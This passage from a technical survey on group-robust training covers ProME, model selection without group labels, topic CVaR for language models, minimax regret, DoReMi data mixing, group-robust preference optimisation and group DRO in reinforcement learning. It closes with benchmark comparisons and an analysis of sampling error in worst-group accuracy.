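*ProME* infers the groups from the network it is training instead of a separate reference model. It first trains the network with ERM for a few epochs and averages the features of each class into a prototype. It then computes a margin for each training example, which is the example's similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. The half of the examples with the lower margins forms one environment, and the rest form the other. Training continues with penalties that discourage differences in loss and calibration between the two environments.

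The second stage takes several saved versions of the network and fits a new last layer to each on validation data, weighting every group equally. The version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy becomes the final model. ProME needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses those of the validation set to track training, fit the last layer, tune its penalty and choose the final model. This choice may partly reflect overfitting, since the last layers are fitted to the same validation data used to compare them.

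| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| GSR, which also reweights examples by their estimated influence | 92.9% | 87.0% | 71.7% | 83.9% |
| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |

About three quarters of ProME's average lead over GSR comes from CivilComments. The figures for the other methods come from their original papers, so differences in tuning and setup may explain part of the lead.

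The paper's controlled comparisons on Waterbirds give little support to the new way of forming groups. Across four variants, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The standard design had the lowest accuracy after refitting, below a variant that split the examples by loss and one that left out the penalties, though the differences are within the variation between runs. In a separate test, fitting the last layer to balanced training data instead of validation data lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 73.8%. Most of ProME's success on Waterbirds therefore seems to depend on the labelled validation set.

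The paper also reports that images with a conflicting background made up 68% of the low-margin environment. This can't describe the Waterbirds training set, which has only 240 such images, so they could make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. The figure apparently comes from a selection of test images, where conflicts are far more common. On the training images, the reported balanced accuracy of 0.74 implies that the low-margin half contained about 96% of the conflicting images, along with about nine times as many images without a conflict.

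### Choosing a model without group labels

Tuning for average accuracy, the obvious choice when validation data have no group labels, worked badly in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Yang and colleagues cite that work for a drop of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with Just Train Twice, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when it was tuned for average accuracy. The CelebA figure is lower than that of ERM with worst-group tuning. Tuning for average accuracy tended to favour weaker penalties and longer training, under which weights lose their effect.

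A small validation set with group labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%, probably because so small a set has only about seven images of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 images, was enough.

Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by their validation accuracy on the worst class works surprisingly well. This requires no group labels, only the class labels that every validation example already has. It can help because the worst group often belongs to a rare class, as waterbirds on land and blond men do.

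A small group's effect on the criterion depends on its share of the class. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water. Its accuracy for all waterbirds is 84.5% if both backgrounds are equally common in the validation set. With the proportions of the training set, it is 95.1%, and the low accuracy on land barely shows.

Validation losses are less reliable for choosing a model. Zhai and colleagues tried selecting the model with the lowest CVaR or DORO risk on the validation set, but found neither satisfactory and left the problem open. *ProME* collects more recent results, including some for XRM, a method that infers groups without any group labels. Group DRO trained with XRM's inferred groups averaged 83.1% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, close to the 83.4% it averaged with the true groups. The two figures come from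 separate studies, but they suggest that a lack of group labels need not reduce accuracy much on these benchmarks.

### Groups that are too coarse or wrong

Even complete group labels may describe the wrong groups. If a hidden subgroup makes up a fraction $s$ of a known group with error rate $R_g$, the subgroup's error rate can be as high as $R_g/s$. For example, a model with an 8% error rate on a group could have a 40% error rate on a fifth of its members. Group DRO cannot correct this while another known group has a higher loss.

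Random mistakes in the group labels do the most damage to small groups. If annotators record the wrong background for 2% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, about 21 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are labeled as waterbirds on land and make up 28% of that group. If the model misclassifies 40% of the images that truly belong to the group and 4% of the mislabeled ones, the group's measured error rate is 30%, and group DRO gives the group less weight than it should.

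The CivilComments benchmark measures accuracy on 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight identities and whether the comment is toxic. Group DRO requires each example to belong to exactly one group, so Liu and colleagues trained it with four coarser groups, defined by toxicity and whether the comment mentions any identity. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.9%, hardly better than the 69.3% of Just Train Twice. The coarse groups may explain why group DRO lacked its usual advantage, although balancing the two classes also did about as well on this dataset.

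Group labels can also be accurate but uninformative. The coloured digits come with two environments, and colour's correlation with the label is 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. Because colour predicts the label well in both, the environments provide little evidence that colour is unreliable. Invariant training reached 65.5% test accuracy with these environments and 68.4% with the ones that Creager and colleagues inferred, a difference of about one standard deviation.

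*ProME* gives a theorem that bounds the effect of such mismatches. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and every true group's distribution is within total variation distance $\rho$ of some inferred environment's distribution, then the worst true group's risk is at most the worst environment's risk plus $\rho$. On Waterbirds, the lower half of the training set contains 2,398 images, of which at most 56, or 2.3%, are waterbirds on land. This makes $\rho$ at least 0.977, so even if the model makes no errors in either environment, the accuracy that the theorem guarantees on that group is no higher than 2.3%.

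## Language models and groups of unequal difficulty

As Słowik and Bottou warned, plain group DRO can sacrifice performance on other groups for a small gain on one that is inherently hard. Topics in a text collection can differ in inherent difficulty. For example, news stories can continue in more ways than restaurant reviews, so they can be harder to predict even for a perfect model.

A language model gives every sentence $x$ a probability $p_\theta(x)$, and its log loss on the sentence is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Let $p_z$ be the distribution of sentences on topic $z$. The lowest average log loss that any model can reach on the topic is its entropy,

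$$H_z = E_{x \sim p_z}[-\log p_z(x)].$$

Suppose a toy language has 10 equally likely review sentences and 1,000 equally likely news sentences, so the entropies are 2.3 and 6.9 nats. The model has learned the distribution of sentences within each group, and its only free parameter is the total probability it gives to reviews. Reviews make up 10% of the training data.

| Training minimises | Probability of reviews | Loss on reviews | Loss on news |
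|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 10% | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Log loss on the worse topic | 1% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Excess loss on the worse topic | 50% | 3.0 | 7.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, minimising the worse topic's log loss lowers the loss on news by only 0.1 and raises the loss on reviews by 2.3, so ordinary training is better for a model used only on reviews. Subtracting each topic's entropy before comparing the losses, as in the last row, corrects this problem.

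### Subtracting the entropy

Excess loss is a model's loss on a group minus the loss that a reference model, or the best possible model, reaches there. With the best possible model as the reference, it follows from splitting the average log loss into two parts:

$$E_{p_z}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H_z + E_{p_z}\left[\log \frac{p_z(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = H_z + \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the topic to the model. It is zero if the model's distribution equals the topic's and positive otherwise. Oren and colleagues therefore replace the log loss with the baselined loss $\log p_z(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$, whose average on a topic is this divergence. Their method, topic CVaR, solves

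$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_z q_z\, \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $q$ ranges over the capped set of topic shares described earlier.

In the toy language, a model that gives reviews a total probability of $w$ has an excess loss of $-\log w$ on reviews and $-\log(1-w)$ on news. The larger of these losses is smallest at $w = 0.5$, where both are 0.69. Neither can reach zero because one model has to cover both topics.

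Like Sagawa and colleagues' adjustments for group size, the entropies affect training only by changing which topics the adversary picks.

$H_z$ is unknown in practice, so Oren and colleagues estimate it with a bigram model for each topic, which predicts every word from the one before it. Such a simple model overestimates the entropy. If the overestimate is the same for all topics, it does no harm, because it lowers all the excess losses equally. If it is 0.5 larger for one topic than for the others, that topic's excess loss is 0.5 too low relative to theirs, and the topic may get too little weight.

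### Restaurant reviews mixed with newswire

In 2019, Oren and colleagues tested topic CVaR by training language models on mixtures of Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. Every mixture contained the same 500,000 Yelp sentences and up to 4.5 million newswire sentences, so Yelp made up 10% of the largest mixture. The test set contained only Yelp sentences.

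The training method did not use the sentences' origins. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, sorted the sentences into 10 topics. Ordinary training and topic CVaR both used Transformer language models with the same architecture and settings.

The metric is perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Ordinary training gave a perplexity on Yelp of 32 when the training data was Yelp alone and 43 when it was the mixture with 10% Yelp. Topic CVaR lowered the perplexity of 43 by 5.5 points, half of the increase.

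Part of the increase may come from training on fewer reviews rather than from a conflict between the topics. Every run had 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, or 15 million sentences. When Yelp's share was 10%, only about 1.5 million of these were from Yelp, far fewer than for a model trained on Yelp alone. A longer run might have closed part of the gap. Topic CVaR partly makes up for the shortage of reviews by taking larger steps on the topics where the model is behind.

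Perplexity on Yelp improved slightly when newswire made up 30% of the training data, and it rose sharply only once Yelp's share fell below 40%. Without any newswire, topic CVaR and ordinary training did equally well. Topic CVaR also came close to a version that used the true source of each sentence instead of the LDA topics, so errors in the topics did little harm here.

The models were also tested on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Like restaurant reviews, these often mention service, but they say more about rooms and locations and less about food. They are not a subpopulation of the training data, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover them. Topic CVaR still lowered perplexity by 4 points. Protecting one kind of review apparently helped with a similar kind, though this was only one test on closely related data.

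Two further experiments each removed one part of the method. Without topics, the adversary could reweight single sentences, and perplexity on Yelp exceeded 80 for every mixture, much worse than with ordinary training. Without the baseline, the model failed in the same way as in the toy language, concentrating almost entirely on newswire, the corpus with the higher entropy, and doing worse on Yelp as Yelp's share fell.

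In the main experiments, Oren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to Yelp's true share of the training data, which a developer usually wouldn't know. They used 0.2 when the share was lower than that, because smaller values made training unstable. A wrong value raised perplexity by two to three points. At a Yelp share of 10%, every value they tried still beat ordinary training.

The robust model improved on Yelp partly by losing performance on common newswire sentences, where ordinary training did better. Within Yelp, topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to typical remarks about food and service, but ordinary training did better on sentences about accidents and addresses, which resemble news.

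### Minimax regret

Subtracting the best achievable loss also makes sense outside language modelling. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define the regret of a model $f$ on a distribution $P$ as

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f) = R_P(f) - \inf_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f'),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of available models. Minimax regret optimisation picks the model whose largest regret over the possible test distributions is smallest. The benchmark is the best model in $\mathcal{F}$, so regret also leaves out errors that no available model can avoid. Słowik and Bottou's calibrated objective becomes minimax regret if each allowance $r_g$ equals the lowest risk that any available model reaches on that group.

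In one of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the task is to predict a number with a constant, and the loss is the squared error. In group 1 the number is always 0.1. In group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has a risk of 0.25. Only two models are available.

| Prediction | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
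| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because that prediction does slightly better on the noisy group, although it is far from the truth in the other group. Minimax regret chooses 0.3. If any constant prediction were allowed, DRO would choose 0.5, the best prediction for group 2 alone, and minimax regret would still choose 0.3, halfway between the two group means.

Minimizing the worst regret can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on group 1 and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on group 2. The first model sets a benchmark of zero on group 1, although it is useless on group 2. The second model's worst regret is then 0.5 and the third's is 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second, even though the third's risk is 0.5 lower on group 2 and only 0.01 higher on group 1. DRO selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice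 here.

They also prove that regret can be easier to estimate than risk. Let $B$ be the largest factor by which any test distribution reweights the training distribution. With $n$ training examples, the learned model's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible worst regret by at most an amount of order $B/\sqrt n$. For the squared loss and a convex set of models, this bound improves to $B/n$, whereas DRO's corresponding error can't in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

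Their algorithm repeatedly solves weighted training problems, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples, which rules it out for large language models. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) uses stochastic methods to address this.

### DoReMi

Developers of language models have to decide how much web text, computer code, encyclopedia text and so on to train on. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to make this decision. The groups are domains, defined by where the text came from. DoReMi has three steps:

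1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over all training steps.
3. Use these average weights as the domains' shares in a new training set, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The robust model is only a by-product. This is a practical case of Słowik and Bottou's view of DRO as a search for a training distribution. However, the average of the weights over a training run is not necessarily the mixture for which the proxy is optimal.

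The reference model replaces the bigram baselines. It has the same architecture and size as the proxy, which keeps their losses on a similar scale, but its loss may still be far from a domain's entropy. In the second step, DoReMi computes the excess loss for each token (a word or part of a word) and replaces negative values with zero, since the group DRO algorithm requires a non-negative loss. This can overstate the excess. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of the tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the two models have the same average loss, but the computed excess loss is 0.25.

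Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. They used two small models with 280 million parameters to set each domain's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% with The Pile's default shares to 26.6% with the new ones. With the new shares, the model took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy it reached after 200,000 steps with the default shares.

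The new shares differed greatly from the defaults. Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, went from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the log loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from very predictable domains, can learn little from very unpredictable ones, and improves on both by training on the domains in between.

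They also checked whether the reference model was necessary, using 280-million-parameter models throughout. The table gives the log loss per token of models trained with the resulting shares.

| How the shares were chosen | Worst domain | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's defaults | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| Excess loss (DoReMi) | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Proxy's loss alone | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Reference model's loss alone, favouring easy domains | 4.27 | 4.18 |

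Putting weight on the domain with the highest raw loss worsened performance even on the worst domain. This agrees with Oren and colleagues' experiment without the baseline, but the two studies are not fully independent because Percy Liang is an author of both.

The 8-billion-parameter baseline has a puzzlingly similar log loss in every domain, from novels to source code to mathematics exercises, with values between 1.58 and 1.71. Such domains usually differ much more in predictability, and those differences are the reason for using excess loss. The per-domain figures therefore call for some caution, but the accuracy gains don't depend on them.

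DoReMi's shares also depend on the size of the small models. When these had one billion parameters, DoReMi gave the largest share, 33%, to a different web collection, OpenWebText2, and only 12% to Pile-CC. The large model trained with these shares reached 22.4% accuracy, above the baseline but well below the 26.6% reached with the smaller proxy.

At that size, group DRO also produced a poor proxy model, with a higher loss than an ordinarily trained model in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well for larger models. They suggest drawing more examples from important domains instead of scaling up their losses.

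On a second dataset, used for Google's GLaM model, DoReMi's first round gave about the same accuracy as equal shares. A second round, using a new reference model trained on the resulting mixture, matched the accuracy of shares that others had tuned directly on the test tasks. Because the reference model affects the result this much, a developer may need several rounds to get a good mixture.

### Tests of DoReMi by other researchers

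*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods for choosing data shares against the simplest alternative, equal shares for every group. The tests used models with 160 million parameters, trained on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another public text collection. No existing method, DoReMi included, consistently had a lower average perplexity than equal shares. The existing methods were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse, even though they needed extra training runs.

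Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to how the methods estimate the effect of each group's share. They describe these effects with a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on group $j$ lowers the loss on group $i$. In DoReMi, all entries with $i \ne j$ are zero. If training on web pages also lowers the loss on Wikipedia, DoReMi lowers Wikipedia's weight because its excess loss has fallen, but does not directly raise the weight on web pages. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, methods whose matrices were further from the best-fitting one tended to do worse.

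The comparison doesn't directly contradict Xie and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues measured average perplexity, while DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss. Their models were also much smaller, and equal shares may be a stronger baseline than The Pile's defaults. They also proposed a rival method, which estimates the whole matrix during training and beat equal shares in all six settings, by 0.27 points on average.

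The documentation of an open-source reimplementation, also titled *DoReMi*, describes a test closer to the original. Its author used 280-million-parameter models to choose shares for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, trained on The Pile for 70,000 steps. In 15 of the 22 domains, test loss was lower with these shares than with shares proportional to the amount of text. In the author's earlier experiments, DoReMi matched a known good mixture but did not improve on it. The author recommends DoReMi to people who don't yet have a good mixture.

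*DoGE: Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation* criticises DoReMi for depending strongly on its reference model. Together, the outside tests support the modest claim that DoReMi can improve on a poor initial mixture. They don't confirm a gain as large as the one on the 8-billion-parameter model, because nobody tried to reproduce that result at the same scale.

### Relative progress on target tasks

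A developer who knows which tasks the model should do well on can use the tasks as groups. *GRAPE* (2025) does this with two sets of weights, one for the target tasks and one for the domains in the training data. Instead of excess loss, it compares the tasks' rates of improvement. For a task $n$ with loss $l_n$, the rate at step $t$ is

$$r_n^{(t)} = \frac{l_n(\theta_t) - l_n(\theta_{t+1})}{l_n(\theta_t)}.$$

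The method gives more weight to the tasks that improve most slowly and chooses the domain weights to raise the lowest rate of improvement. For small steps, a domain helps a task if their gradients point in similar directions, so domains that help the slowest tasks gain weight. Calculating the gradients for all tasks and domains at every step would require a lot of compute.

Dividing by the loss puts tasks with large and small losses on the same scale and removes the need for a reference model. But it can still give more weight to a task whose loss can't fall any further. Suppose one task is already at its entropy of 3.0, while another improves from 2.00 to 1.98. Their rates of improvement are 0% and 1%, so the first task gets more weight. Its excess loss is zero, so weighting by excess loss wouldn't favor it. GRAPE's approach therefore suits tasks that all still have room to improve. No one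 seems to have independently confirmed its gains.

### People with different preferences

Groups can also be groups of people. After pretraining, developers often adjust a language model with human judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

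$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_{ref}$ is a fixed copy from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

If most of the judgements come from one group, the average loss mostly reflects that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead minimises the largest of the groups' average losses, which gives each group its own weight in the DPO gradient.

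The loss includes the fixed copy $\pi_{ref}$, but this doesn't correct for the group's difficulty. Groups can differ in difficulty here too, because their members may disagree. Suppose everyone in two groups compares the same two answers. If 95% of the first group prefer the same answer, the lowest possible average loss on that group is 0.20. If only 60% of the second group agree, the lowest possible loss is 0.67. Worst-group training could then concentrate on the divided group even after the model had learned its preferences as well as possible. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would avoid this, but would require estimating that loss. Independent tests of this method also seem to be lacking.

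### Reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty

Developers also train language models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to this training. The method groups problems by their difficulty for the current model, measured by how often at least one of eight answers to a problem was correct in recent attempts. A problem moves to another group as the model gets better at it.

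The underlying algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which "group" means the set of answers to one problem. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero.

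Panaganti and colleagues keep a moving average $S_b$ of the GRPO loss in each difficulty group $b$ and multiply the advantages there by $\exp(\eta S_b)$, with limits on the size of $S_b$ and of the weight. They compute these weights afresh from the moving averages, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the old weights at every step. A lasting difference in loss therefore gives a fixed ratio of weights instead of a growing one. With exact losses $L_b$, this amounts to minimising a smoothed maximum,

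$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_b e^{\eta L_b},$$

which exceeds the largest loss by at most $(\log m)/\eta$ for $m$ groups.

They don't subtract a baseline for each group's difficulty. Extra weight on unsolvable problems does little harm here, because a problem with no correct answers has zero advantages whatever its weight. But the GRPO loss is a doubtful measure of difficulty. Because the advantages for each problem sum to zero, the part of the loss that depends on them is zero for every problem, easy or hard, just after the model has written its answers. The rest of the loss is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The groups' losses can also differ once the model has changed since writing the answers.

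In the experiments, the weight moved towards problems where at least one of eight answers was correct about 60% to 90% of the time. If the answers are independent, each is correct roughly 11% to 25% of the time. Such problems are hard but solvable, so the model often gives both correct and wrong answers to them. Learning from such mixed answers may explain the gains better than protecting the worst group does.

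A second method leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four. Under a simplified model of the noise, the best number is proportional to the standard deviation of the gradient from a single answer. If two equally common groups have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the model should write two answers per problem in the first and six in the second.

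Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted groups | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

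These figures are averages over benchmarks, so they don't show what happened to the worst group. They also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can overstate the performance of a method whose results fluctuate during training.

Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6% with reweighting. A more standard version of group DRO, with fixed classes as groups, reached 37.7%, so most of the gain came without the new weighting rule. The new rule spread its weight over about 24 groups, more than the ten difficulty levels described for the method, so this study apparently used a different grouping. All of these results come from the method's developers and seem not to have been independently replicated yet.

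## Results across benchmarks with changed proportions

Developers of robust training methods usually choose their own networks, settings and amount of tuning, so accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues ran 20 methods under one protocol on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. In nine of the datasets, the training and test data contain the same subpopulations. These nine cover photographs (Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors), text (MultiNLI and CivilComments) and medical data (three collections of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes). In the other three, the test data include subpopulations that are absent from training.

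For every method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and trained it again with three random seeds. Sixteen trials have only a 56% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations. For group DRO on images, the search covered the learning rate, batch size and step size of the group weights, but not the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty or the adjustment for group size, both of which raised group DRO's accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

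Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with group labels for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, and for neither. Without group labels, they treated each class as a group in group DRO and selected models by worst-class accuracy on the validation data.

### Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance

To separate different kinds of shift, Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features $x_{core}$, which define the label, and its attributes $a$. By Bayes' theorem,

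$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in the source and target, so a shift must come from the attribute factor or the class shares $P(y)$.

With a spurious correlation, the attribute factor depends on the label in the source but not in the target. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds have a land background. If the background depends only on the kind of bird, a land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by 19 in training, but the correct multiplier in the balanced test set is 1. Similarly, in one of the X-ray datasets, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from a hospital in Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, so a model can base its predictions on signs of the hospital instead of the disease.

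Class imbalance affects predictions through the class prior $P(y)$. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.3 to 1 in training, which multiplies the odds of "landbird" by another 3.3. In CheXpert, Stanford's X-ray dataset, one class makes up about 90% of the data.

Attribute imbalance means that one value of the attribute is rare whatever the label. For example, about 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word. If the value is equally rare in every class, the numerator and denominator of the attribute factor in Yang and colleagues' formula are equal, so the factor is 1. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that attribute imbalance also acts through this factor. In this case, a flexible model with unlimited data would have no bias. The harm must come from having few examples with the rare value, or from a model too simple to fit both values, and reweighting can't supply new examples.

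Their results are consistent with this explanation. They split each network into its features and its final classifier and balanced the training of one part at a time. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 (apparently percentage points) under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing the features helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1.

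However, these results are for the setting without group labels, where balancing means weighting the classes equally. Without labels for which sentences contain a negation, a method can't balance sentences that have one against those that don't. Yang and colleagues report small overall gains under attribute imbalance even with group labels, but group DRO did well on MultiNLI, whose attribute is the most unevenly distributed in the benchmark.

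### Group DRO with and without group labels

The table gives worst-group test accuracies, in percent, for the photograph and text datasets when group labels are available. For every method, Yang and colleagues chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
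| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

The three robust methods average between 80.0% and 81.0%, compared with 69.0% for ERM. As in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, group DRO clearly leads only on MultiNLI. Its 78.6% on Waterbirds is 12.8 points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, probably in part because the search didn't include strong penalties. A new method that beats group DRO in this benchmark may therefore not beat a well-tuned version.

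The next table shows results without group labels, when group DRO minimises the loss of the worst class. The second column gives the difference between the shares of the most and least common classes in the training data.

| Dataset | Difference in class shares (points) | ERM | Group DRO over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two hospitals) | 97 | 50.1 | 59.2 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 81 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
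| CheXpert (X-rays) | 80 | 41.7 | 74.7 |
| CelebA | 70 | 57.6 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 20 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 | 66.4 | 64.1 |

Group DRO raises the average over these nine datasets from 64.4% to 70.6%, but more than half of that increase comes from CheXpert. The gains are largest where class frequencies are very unequal, except on CivilComments. MultiNLI's classes are almost equally common, so treating them as groups gives the method nothing useful to correct.

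The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of training method. With ERM and a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, 69.9% after pretraining on 14 million, and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. That is an increase of 31.5 points, compared with 9.5 from group DRO in the first table. However, moving from the smaller to the larger ImageNet collection did not help a ResNet-50.

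### Sampling error with 100 test examples

Suppose a model classifies 80 of a group's 100 test examples correctly. The standard error of this accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four points, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 88%. Reducing the standard error to two points takes 400 examples, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600.

If a second model with about the same accuracy classifies a separate set of 100 examples, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. Testing both models on the same 100 examples is more precise. If they disagree on ten and the second is right on eight of those, it scores six points higher, with a standard error of about 3.1 points.

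Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies can also bias the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If four groups have 100 test examples each and a model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 76%. For a model with a true accuracy of 78% in one group and 95% in the other three, it averages about 78%, because the same group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy. The comparison then favours the second model, although its true worst-group accuracy is lower.

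The standard deviations in Yang and colleagues' tables do not include sampling error from the choice of test examples, since all the training runs use the same ones. On MetaShift, two methods scored 84.6% and 81.5% with no variation between runs, which is consistent with 55 and 53 correct answers out of 65. If the smallest test group has 65 images, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is larger than group DRO's 3.0-point gain over ERM.

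### WILDS and the overlapping groups of CivilComments

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real use. In one of them, models classify satellite images into 62 classes, and the groups are regions of the world. The test images are several years newer than the training images, so the distribution within each region may also have changed, and group DRO doesn't guard against that.

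CivilComments is closer to a pure change in proportions. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with group labels, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 70.6% for group DRO and 73.3% for balanced sampling. Idrissi and colleagues also found group DRO slightly behind simple balancing. Liu and colleagues used coarse groups for group DRO, but this was probably not its main problem on this dataset, because it did hardly better when Yang and colleagues distinguished eight identities.

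The benchmark's 16 groups make worst-group accuracy hard to estimate. The smallest group has 0.7% of the training comments. If it has the same share of the 71,854 test comments, or about 490, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.1 points. If all 16 groups had a true accuracy of 70% and this standard error, with independent errors, the lowest measured accuracy would average 66.3%.

The errors are not independent because the groups overlap. A comment that mentions both Muslims and women counts in two groups, so one mistake lowers both accuracies. If every pair of groups shared half of its comments, the errors would have a correlation of 0.5 and the lowest accuracy would average 67.4%. The actual bias depends on how much each pair overlaps and how far apart the true accuracies are. Researchers can roughly estimate this bias by randomly resampling whole comments many times and recomputing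 all 16 accuracies each time.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

The table reports precision and calibration error because group accuracies do not show how far a user can trust a particular prediction. The precision of a class is the fraction of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Each cell gives the figure for ERM first and then the figure for group DRO, both in percent. The models are the same as in the comparison with group labels.

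| Dataset | Average accuracy | Precision on the worst class | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 88.8 | 60.7 / 70.9 | 12.9 / 9.1 |
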